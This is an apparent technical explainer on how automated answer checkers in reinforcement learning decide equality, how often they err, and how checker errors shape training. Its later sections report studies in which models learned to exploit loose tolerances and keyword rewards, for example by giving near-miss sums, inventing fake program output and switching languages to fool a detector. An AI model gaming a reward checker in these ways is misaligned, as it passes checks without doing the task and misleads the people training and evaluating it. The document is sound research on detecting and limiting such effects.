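The two logarithms are about 1.1462158 and 2.2924317. LLL, an algorithm that finds whole-number relations between decimal numbers, returns the candidate relation that twice the first equals the second. Agreement to any number of digits can still be a coincidence, so Calcium checks the relation exactly. Since $(\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})^2 = 5 + 2\sqrt{6}$, the relation holds up to a whole-number multiple of $2\pi i$, because complex logarithms of the same number can differ by such a multiple. Calcium then computes a ball containing that whole number, and the only whole number in the ball is 0, which proves the equation.

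Johansson reported in 2020 that SymPy failed to simplify this quotient. Maple and Mathematica may use similar methods, but he found their procedures undocumented, so a user can't tell whether an answer of "true" from them has been proved.

To compare speed, he gave several systems a list of $N$ numbers and had them apply the discrete Fourier transform, which mixes the numbers using complex weights, and then its inverse. The systems had to prove that the result equalled the original list. These are some of the times in seconds:

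| $n$th number in the list | $N$ | SymPy | Maple | Mathematica | Calcium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 16 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 20 | Failed | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| $\log n$ | 16 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.025 |
| $\log n$ | 20 | Failed | 0.74 | 45 | 0.046 |
| $\log n$ | 100 | Failed | Over 1,000 | Over 60 | 26 |
| $e^{2\pi i/n}$ | 16 | Over 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

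Mathematica ran on a faster computer with a limit of 60 seconds. Calcium's developer ran these tests on his own library, and the other systems have changed since 2020. The tests also involve far more arithmetic than a typical benchmark answer. Still, Calcium was several hundred times faster than SymPy in most rows where SymPy finished, which suggests that some of the time limits and failures in current checkers come from the choice of library.

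### Richardson's theorem

For formulas with variables, there is a limit that no library can overcome. In 1968 Daniel Richardson considered the expressions in one real variable $x$ that can be built from

- the rational numbers, $\pi$, $\log 2$ and $x$,
- addition, subtraction and multiplication,
- the sine, the exponential and the absolute value, applied to any expression already built.

He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in this class, whether its value is 0 for all real $x$. So no equivalence checker can accept all such formulas and always give the right verdict, since two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is 0 everywhere.

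The proof goes back to equations in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation in several unknowns has a solution in whole numbers. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 exactly when $x$ is a whole number, so expressions with sines can encode such equations. Richardson used them to construct expressions for which no algorithm can decide whether they are ever negative. The absolute value turns this into a question about equality, because

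$$|g(x)| - g(x)$$

is 0 for all $x$ exactly when $g$ is never negative. Later mathematicians showed that the exponential and $\log 2$ aren't needed. Sines can't be dropped entirely, however. Tarski proved that an algorithm exists for statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison.

The theorem still allows a program to prove that two formulas are different. All functions in Richardson's class are continuous, so if two of them differ at some point, they differ on an interval, which contains fractions. A program that works through all fractions while raising the precision will eventually detect such a difference, by finding a point where the ball for the difference excludes 0. But there is no general way to tell when the search has run long enough to conclude that the formulas are equal.

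### Constants and Schanuel's conjecture

Richardson's theorem is about functions, and more can be done for constants. Richardson later developed a procedure that tests whether two numbers are equal when they are built from the rationals with arithmetic, roots of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Any answer it gives is correct, and it always stops if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

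The conjecture concerns complex numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that no sum of rational multiples of them is 0 unless all the multipliers are 0. It states that among the $2n$ numbers

$$z_1, \dots, z_n,\; e^{z_1}, \dots, e^{z_n},$$

at least $n$ are algebraically independent. Numbers are algebraically independent if no polynomial with rational coefficients, apart from the zero polynomial, is 0 when we substitute them for its variables.

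If $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = \pi i$, the four numbers are 1, $\pi i$, $e$ and −1. The conjecture implies that two of them are algebraically independent. Those two can't include 1 or −1, so they must be $\pi i$ and $e$, which means no polynomial relation connects $e$ and $\pi$. Nobody has proved even this consequence of the conjecture, or that $\pi + e$ is irrational.

If the conjecture is true, every equality between constants of this kind follows from ordinary algebra and the familiar rules for exponentials and logarithms, so a thorough enough search finds it. The procedure would run forever on a counterexample, but a benchmark answer that provided one would be a major discovery in number theory. Whether the conjecture is true therefore hardly matters for marking in practice.

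Two other obstacles matter more. Johansson noted in 2020 that apparently nobody had ever implemented the whole procedure, and Calcium covers only part of it. And a guarantee that a program will stop isn't a guarantee that it will stop soon. The number

$$\exp\left(-e^{-e^N}\right)$$

is always less than 1. For $N = 10$, it differs from 1 only after about 9,600 decimal places, and for $N = 20$ after about 210 million. The precision ladder would need that many digits to tell it from 1.

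### What a checker can decide in practice

How much of this affects a benchmark depends on the kinds of answers it contains:

| Kind of answer | Can a program always decide equality? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers and fractions | Yes | Exact arithmetic |
| Constants with roots | Yes, but the cost grows with the degree | Polynomials and gaps |
| Constants with π, exponentials and logarithms | Yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Proved relations and balls |
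| Values of special functions, such as the gamma function | No general method is known | Known identities and balls |
| Quotients of polynomials | Yes | Exact algebra |
| Formulas with sines and absolute values | No | Simplification and balls at test points |

Formulas in the last row are common in calculus, but the theorem rules out only a method that works for all of them. The expressions in Richardson's proof encode equations in many unknowns and do not resemble answers such as $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ or $\sin^2 x$. When a checker fails to prove two ordinary answers equal, the more likely causes are a missing rewriting rule, a short time limit or an algorithm that nobody has implemented.

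For formulas with variables, the checker can run the ladder at each test point. If it substitutes exact fractions and the ball for the difference excludes 0 at a point where both formulas are defined, the formulas can't be equal.

Rejecting a wrong closed-form constant rarely takes more than one or two levels of precision, which is usually much less work than simplifying its difference from the reference answer. Snopov and Magai's pipeline could use 128-bit ball arithmetic to reject most wrong constants with certainty before they reach the model judges.

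## How often checkers err and what random errors do to training

Several groups have measured how often checkers are wrong about answers that language models wrote. Their figures are hard to compare because the studies divide by different totals. The two rates that matter for training are the false rejection rate $\rho^-$, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and the false acceptance rate $\rho^+$, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Many papers report recall and precision instead. Recall is $1-\rho^-$, but precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is not $1-\rho^+$.

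### Measured error rates

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measures both recall and precision. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, collected 8,000 model responses and used GPT-4o to judge which were correct. People checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with nearly all of them. On responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model, three rule-based checkers (Math-Verify, Qwen's and verl's) had a precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. It was also lower on responses from stronger models, probably because only strong models solve the questions with complicated answers.

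A precision of 99% sounds as if false acceptances hardly exist. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly and the checker's precision is $P$, the false acceptance rate is

$$\rho^+ = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-\rho^-)\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

A checker with 86% recall and 99% precision accepts 0.9% of wrong answers when the model is right half the time, but 7.8% when the model is right 90% of the time. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so even a small number of false acceptances is a larger share of them.

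In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. They generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. Two language models then judged these responses, and each counted as correct only if both judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake.

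The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were right, which differs from the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. There were about a million responses in all. If nearly all the responses outside the rejected set were accepted and right, the false rejection rate was around 10%, close to the other study's 14%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

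| Checker | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based checkers, *From Accuracy to Robustness* | 14% of right answers | Under 1% of accepted answers |
| Prime Verifier, Xu and colleagues | 38.5% of rejected answers | Not measured |
| Rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues | 10.4% of all answers | 0% of all answers |
| Model judge, Cai and colleagues | 16.2% of all answers | 33.6% of all answers |

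The paper shows two of the judge's mistakes in full. The model answered a question about the sum $1-2+3-4+\cdots-100$ with an empty box, repeated many times, and the judge accepted it. On another question, the model gave 0.028672, which exactly equals the reference answer, 448/15625, but both the judge and the rule-based checker rejected it.

Judges can also lean towards rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR, cites a model trained to score mathematical answers that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The survey also reports that rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, with a recall of 35% to 58% on general science questions.

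When a pipeline sends a judge only the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, the judge still accepts some wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accepted 59% of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best judge in that test accepted 86% of the right answers, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A smaller judge raised the whole pipeline's recall by about three points and left precision above 98%, since the rule-based checker had already accepted most of the right answers.

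### Why these samples say little about numerical comparison

Few of the measured errors involve rounding or tolerances. Xu and colleagues again used a language model, this time to sort the false rejections by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, followed by differences in formatting, such as missing spaces, and in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. A numerical comparison would have prevented the error with 0.028672.

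Tolerances rarely cause false acceptances in such samples, but these errors can still matter in training. Suppose that one wrong answer in 2,000 is close enough to the reference to pass. A sample of 250 wrong answers would contain no such case 88% of the time, and a study would then report a false acceptance rate of zero. A training run that grades a million wrong answers would reward about 500 of them. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of $n$ wrong answers has no false acceptances, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$, or 1.2% for 250 answers. The September 2026 audit found its off-by-one acceptances only because its author wrote such answers on purpose.

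Errors can also go uncounted when the verdicts treated as true are wrong. In both examples that Cai and colleagues print, Math-Verify's verdict matches the one treated as true. If Math-Verify was the standard throughout, a wrong answer that both it and the rule-based checker accepted would not count as an error.

### What errors do to a score

A model that is right on a share $p$ of the questions gets credit for the right answers that the checker accepts and for the wrong ones that slip through. Its expected score is

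$$(1-\rho^-)\,p + \rho^+(1-p) = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p.$$

In the MATH-500 sample, the rule-based checker makes the score 10.4 points too low. The judge was wrong about 249 of the 500 answers, but its two kinds of error partly cancel, so it makes the score 17.4 points too high. The two scores for the same answers would be 27.8 points apart. Scores can also change when the comparison rule stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the way a program extracts answers can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

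If both error rates are the same for every model, checker errors shrink the differences between models' scores but don't change their ranking. Recall is lower for stronger models, which breaks that assumption. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the checker recognises 92% of its right answers, while another is right 75% of the time and the checker recognises 99%. The better model then scores 73.6%, below the worse model's 74.3%.

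### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Most open reasoning models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses, often eight, and the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}.$$

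The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. In a group of eight, the advantages are:

| Responses accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
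| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last row explains much of the damage from false rejections. When a hard question gets one right answer in eight and the checker rejects it, every answer in the group gets reward 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Xu and colleagues observed this while training on 5,000 hard problems. Early in the run, Prime Verifier accepted no answers for 50% of the questions, while their language-model judges accepted none for 35%. So about 15% of the questions had a right answer that produced no training signal. By the end of training, around half of the questions had had at least one right answer falsely rejected.

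A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of this size. With a false acceptance rate of 10%, the checker accepts at least one answer in 57% of all-wrong groups.

### Random errors and the factor J

A checker's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question or anything else about the response. For example, a checker would make random errors if it tossed a weighted coin to decide whether to report the wrong verdict. Errors that depend on other features of the question or response are systematic, such as accepting answers above 10,000 that are off by one.

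Let $r^*$ be the correct reward and $\tilde r$ the reward that the checker actually gives. With random errors, a right answer gets an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong answer an average of $\rho^+$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If the model is right on a share $p$ of its attempts, the average reward in a large group is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting it, as GRPO does, leaves

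$$J\,(r^*-p).$$

The constant $\rho^+$ has disappeared, and what remains is the error-free signal multiplied by $J$. (It is also the factor by which errors shrink the difference between two models' scores.)

If $J$ is positive, training still pushes in the right direction on average, but more weakly. At $J=0$ the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and the model should drift. If $J$ is negative, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training should make the model worse. Swapping the 1s and 0s then makes $J$ positive.

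Dividing by the standard deviation makes the reduction depend on how often the model is right. Take $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, so that $J=0.7$, and a question that the model gets right 10% of the time. The checker accepts 17% of the responses, and the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers falls by 44%, compared with 30% without the division. The reduction is about 30% when the model is right half the time and 53% when it is right 90% of the time. With these error rates, the signal weakens most on questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

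The counts for the MATH-500 judge are shares of all 500 answers, so they can't go straight into the formula for $J$. But if $c$ of the answers were right, then

$$J = 1-\frac{81}{c}-\frac{168}{500-c}.$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.035 when $c$ is about 205. So the judge's verdicts on this sample were barely more informative than a coin toss, no matter how many answers were right.

### Training with flipped rewards

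Researchers test the prediction by deliberately reversing some of a checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi compare several such experiments, and the results vary widely. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives an average $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is 0, it failed to learn. Both results fit the theory. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

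Which verdicts are reversed also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues stayed within 2 points of the error-free run when they reversed all the rewards in up to 15% of groups, but lost 3.0 to 4.7 points when they reversed 10% of individual rewards, even though $J$ was higher in the second case. The GRPO formula may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and all their rewards are reversed, every reward becomes 1 and every advantage is still 0. Reversing individual rewards gives some of these wrong answers a large positive advantage. The effects should average out over a long run, since every wrong answer is equally likely to receive such an advantage, but they make each step noisier.

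Noise of this kind did much more harm in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. They reversed individual rewards at four levels and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Error-free rewards gave 31.8%:

| $\rho^+$ | $\rho^-$ | $J$ | Ordinary GRPO | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 20.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% |
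| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 17.2% | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 30.5% |

The model was apparently Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scores 20.3% before training. At $J=0.7$, ordinary training gained nothing, and at lower values it left the model worse than before, which slower learning can't explain. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, also lost ability outside mathematics. After training with random errors, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 73.9% to 43.9%, while error-free training left it unchanged.

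The backward correction replaces each reward with $(\tilde r-\rho^+)/J$, whose average equals the correct reward. The standard GRPO formula would cancel this change, because it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that normalisation and scale the rewards by a fixed or slowly changing amount.

The forward correction gives each accepted response the weight $\rho^-$ and each rejected one the weight $\rho^--1$. For a right answer the average weight is

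$$(1-\rho^-)\,\rho^- + \rho^-(\rho^--1) = 0,$$

and for a wrong answer it is $-J$. The model learns by moving away from wrong answers, and the method needs no estimate of $\rho^+$.

These weights are the checker's rewards minus the constant $1-\rho^-$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of training, as the paper notes. The forward correction thus adds no information about which answers are right, yet at $J=0.4$ it raised accuracy from 14.5% to 30.5%. Much of the damage in the "Ordinary GRPO" column must therefore come from how the algorithm handled noisy rewards, perhaps because it magnifies a lone accepted answer. The verdicts still contained enough information for training to get close to the error-free result.

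Many training runs also subtract a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Multiplying the reward by $J$ has the same effect on the best trade-off as multiplying the penalty by $1/J$, so at $J=0.2$ the penalty is effectively five times as strong. The model then settles at a lower accuracy, however long it trains. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs had a fixed length, used this kind of penalty, and omitted clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

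Using larger groups of responses narrows the gap between noisy and error-free training but doesn't close it. Cai and colleagues measured a gap of 9.3 points with 8 responses per question and 6.5 points with 32.

$J$ also weights false rejections and false acceptances equally, but they don't seem to do equal harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues compared the two on programming tasks. At $J=0.3$, a model trained with reward errors that were mostly false rejections scored 16.0, and one trained with mostly false acceptances among the errors scored 14.6. With correct rewards, the score was 20.8.

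Surprisingly, completely random rewards ($J=0$) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping reinforces habits the Qwen model already has. Another is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that strong models in general can gain from random rewards. Researchers haven't settled the question. Of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's count, 44 use Qwen models. A rising MATH-500 score in a study that uses Qwen models is weak evidence that the checker's verdicts were accurate.

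### Does repairing false rejections help?

If false rejections weaken the training signal, recovering the rejected answers should help. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small language model that rechecks answers a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, it added 2.6 to 2.8 points in those training runs, and each step took 6% longer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a second check by an ordinary small model raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%.

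Cai and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used TinyV to recheck a random tenth of the rejections. These are average accuracies on the same six benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Judge alone | Rule-based checker with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
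| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Rechecking alone beat the plain rule-based checker for only one of the four models. This may be because TinyV rechecked only a small share of answers, so two identical right answers could get different rewards if it rechecked only one of them. Adding the forward correction improved on the rule-based checker every time, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But the correction also replaces GRPO's normalisation, so the gain may not come from the estimate of the error rate.

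TinyV's rechecks suggest that the rule-based checker rejected about 78% of the right answers during training, a far higher rate than in the MATH-500 sample. If it accepted almost no wrong ones, $J$ was about 0.22. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 11.3 points when trained on this checker's rewards, while random errors at $J=0.7$ had eliminated its gains.

One difference is that a checker without false acceptances never rewards an answer in a group where every answer is wrong. The other is that real false rejections aren't random. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement by Xin in which errors within a group of eight responses had a correlation of 0.53, although question difficulty may explain some of this. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their format does so consistently, and it accepts the same answers when the model writes them differently. A model can learn the accepted format during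 training, and no formula based on $J$ accounts for this.

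## What happens when a model can learn which wrong answers pass

A numerical tolerance produces systematic errors because it accepts or rejects a wrong answer according to its distance from the reference. Random errors would leave the false acceptance rate unchanged throughout training, but with a tolerance the rate is the share of wrong answers that are close enough, so a model can raise it by giving different wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), whose audit found the step at 10,000, calls such a threshold maximally systematic.

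### A group of eight answers

The sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 equals 79.637. Suppose a model attempts it eight times and gets one exact answer, three near misses and four answers that are far off. These are the advantages that GRPO computes with an exact checker and with one that accepts relative errors below 10%:

| Answer | Relative error | Advantage, exact checker | Advantage, 10% tolerance |
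|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | 0 | +2.65 | +1 |
| 79.627 | 0.013% | −0.38 | +1 |
| 79.737 | 0.13% | −0.38 | +1 |
| 80.637 | 1.3% | −0.38 | +1 |
| 179.637 | 126% | −0.38 | −1 |
| −33.054 | 142% | −0.38 | −1 |
| −79.637 | 200% | −0.38 | −1 |
| 2,066.713 | 2,495% | −0.38 | −1 |

The exact checker gives the same reward to an answer that is wrong in the second decimal place as to an absurd one. The loose checker gives three quarters of the positive advantage to wrong answers, and it rewards near misses as much as the exact answer.

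The loose checker may even help early in training. If three attempts are close and none is exact, an exact checker rewards none of them and the model learns nothing from the question. The loose checker gives the near misses an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77, which pushes the model towards getting the leading digits right. But later, once all eight attempts fall within 10%, every advantage is 0, even if seven of them are wrong.

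Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when wrong answers take a growing share of the accepted ones. They assume that the checker rejects no right answers, and they follow the average effect of training in continuous time. A toy case shows how their condition works. Let $e$, $n$ and $f$ be the shares of exact, near and far-off answers, and give the model one adjustable score for each kind. Training then raises the score of exact answers at the rate $ef$ and the score of near misses at the rate $nf$, so

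$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{n}{e} = (n-e)f.$$

The ratio of near misses to exact answers rises whenever near misses are more common. In the group of eight, they are three times as common. Both become more frequent at first because the far-off answers disappear, but near misses increase more. If near misses start out rarer than exact answers, the ratio falls under the same equation.

A real model has no separate score for each kind of answer, so learning to add carefully makes both exact answers and near misses more likely, and the ratio between them can rise or fall. The general condition in Moya and colleagues includes this overlap, but measuring the overlap requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

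### Training on sums with a loose checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, against checkers with deliberately loose tolerances. The questions were sums of three to six decimal numbers, like the one above, from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates practice problems. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 training steps, each with 64 new questions and four attempts per question.

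One altered checker accepted any relative error below 0.1. Another accepted any relative error below 1, which means any answer between 0 and twice the correct one. The program that generated each sum also provided its exact value, so the researchers could check every response correctly and track how the altered checkers' verdicts diverged from the correct ones.

By about step 50, the false acceptance rate was close to 1 because almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Nearly every attempt earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from. $J$ was about 0, even though the checker stayed the same throughout the run. True accuracy had risen, but it stalled well below the level reached with an exact checker.

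Egashira and colleagues then gave the trained models 500 new questions, with 16 attempts at each. These are the average accuracies:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
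| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects right answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points and OLMo's by 6.1. The 10% tolerance lowered them by 16.4 and 39.2 points. Widening the tolerance tenfold made only a small further difference, presumably because the model had already learned to produce errors that fit the narrower range.

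Even the remaining gains under the loose checkers may overstate how much the models learned. Sampling with less randomness raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%, so some of its improvement to 69.2% after training may come from giving its most likely answer more often rather than from learning to add. Before training, OLMo solved 75.8% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts. That figure fell to 70.4% after training with the 10% tolerance but rose to 96.2% after training with the exact checker.

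The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. With one of the other algorithms, accuracy stayed level until about step 200 and then fell slightly, as the model produced more answers that were close but wrong.

A tolerance of 10% is a thousand times looser than the $10^{-4}$ used in `math_equal`, but Egashira and colleagues also found a problem at the smaller value. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions and often came close to the right sum. Its accuracy stalled at $10^{-4}$ and collapsed at every larger threshold they tried. They suggest that rewarding near-correct answers does little to improve such a model.

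A relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$ can also accept wrong answers when the correct answer is a long decimal. Another of their questions has the answer 1043.9201, and a checker with this tolerance accepts anything from about 1043.82 to 1044.02. A model could round to 1044 and still earn the reward.

Systematic false rejections had much milder effects. When the checker rejected right answers in responses that used `\[`, the LaTeX command for a displayed formula, the models stopped using it and ended up performing almost as well as they did with the exact checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay, because a model can still earn the reward for some right answers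 when the checker falsely rejects others.

### Errors on one side of the truth

The 10% tolerance accepts answers that are too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided checkers, which accept only the half of that range above the right answer or only the half below it. These accept fewer wrong answers than the symmetric checker, so their error rate at the start of training is lower. Their false acceptance rate still rose to nearly 1, and the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers describe this as collapse, whereas training with the symmetric checker only stalled.

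A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model estimates sums with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 2.5% of the right answer. If the checker accepts errors from −10% to +10%, a model whose estimates center on the right answer almost always passes, so shifting them wouldn't help. If the checker accepts only errors from 0 to +10%, the same model passes half the time, but it would pass 95% of the time if its estimates centered 5% too high. A language model doesn't add numbers like this, but the reward still favors errors on the accepted side, and Egashira and colleagues suspect that training pushed their models towards over- or underestimating.

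Most tolerances in real checkers are symmetric. Rounding is an exception, because the reference is rarely in the middle of the range of values that round to the same number. For the reference 0.12345651, nearly all the values that round to the same six decimal places are above it. For other references they are below, so a model that always aimed high would gain nothing on average. It would gain from aiming consistently to one side only if something favored that side across many references, such as somebody having cut the reference answers off after a few digits instead of rounding them.

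### Why some tricks stall training and others ruin it

Both checkers in the table accepted any response that contained a certain keyword, right or wrong, but the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the keyword. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, so accuracy stalled at 64.3% and 54.3%. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. One model trained this way gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

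In neither case did the model just insert the word into an otherwise unchanged response. It learned the whole style of response in which the word usually occurs. Egashira and colleagues therefore measure how good that style is before training. For a pattern $t$, let $S_t$ be the responses that contain it, and let $A_i^*$ be the advantage that an exact checker would give response $i$. The conditional advantage is the average

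$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

It is positive if responses with the pattern are right more often than the model's other responses to the same questions, and negative if they are right less often.

To test the measure, they looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of the model's responses, and trained a separate copy of OLMo for each of about sixty. Each copy got the reward whenever its response contained the phrase. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

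| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

"To the result" occurs in sentences like "add 740.756 to the result", so a model that writes it often is usually doing the sum. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and rewarding it taught the model to copy the prompt repeatedly instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "reason step by", but it was rarer. Correct answers earned more reward before the model learned to repeat it, and the phrase faded.

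The same calculation works for a tolerance if we treat "within 10% of the right answer" as the pattern. Four answers in the group of eight fit it. Under the exact checker, one of them has an advantage of +2.65 and the other three have −0.38 each, so the average is +0.38. By this measure, a tolerance is more like "Certainly" than "python", and this is consistent with the stalls in the base models.

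Conditional advantage doesn't explain the one-sided case. If the checker accepts only errors on the high side, the answer 79.627 drops out and the average rises to +0.63, which predicts a better outcome than with the symmetric tolerance, but the actual outcome was worse. The measure describes a model's responses before training, whereas a one-sided range does harm by shifting the model's answers during training.

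### A training log cannot reveal the problem

Egashira and colleagues could track the false acceptance rate because they had an exact verdict for every response. An engineer who trains on real questions usually has only the checker's verdicts, and Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of these alone can detect accepted errors in general. A training log contains questions, responses, rewards and quantities computed from them. A wrong response that the checker accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so the log is the same as it would be if every accepted response were right.

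No adjustment based on the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the rejection of right answers. Someone has to check a sample of accepted responses by a more reliable method. In experiments, Moya and colleagues used such checks to correct the direction of training. One language model's reward had been rising while its true accuracy fell, and the correction reversed the fall in accuracy.

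Occasional use of an exact checker also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one for one step in ten, the stalled runs mostly recovered, though they were still slow. The false acceptance rate usually still rose to 1 in the other steps. The loose checker then rewarded every attempt equally, so the model could learn only from the exact steps. The "python" run needed an exact checker every second step to avoid collapse.

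### Runs in which little went wrong

Checker errors do not always become this large a problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition-style mathematics and had GPT-4o judge its answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With Math-Verify as the only checker, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout training.

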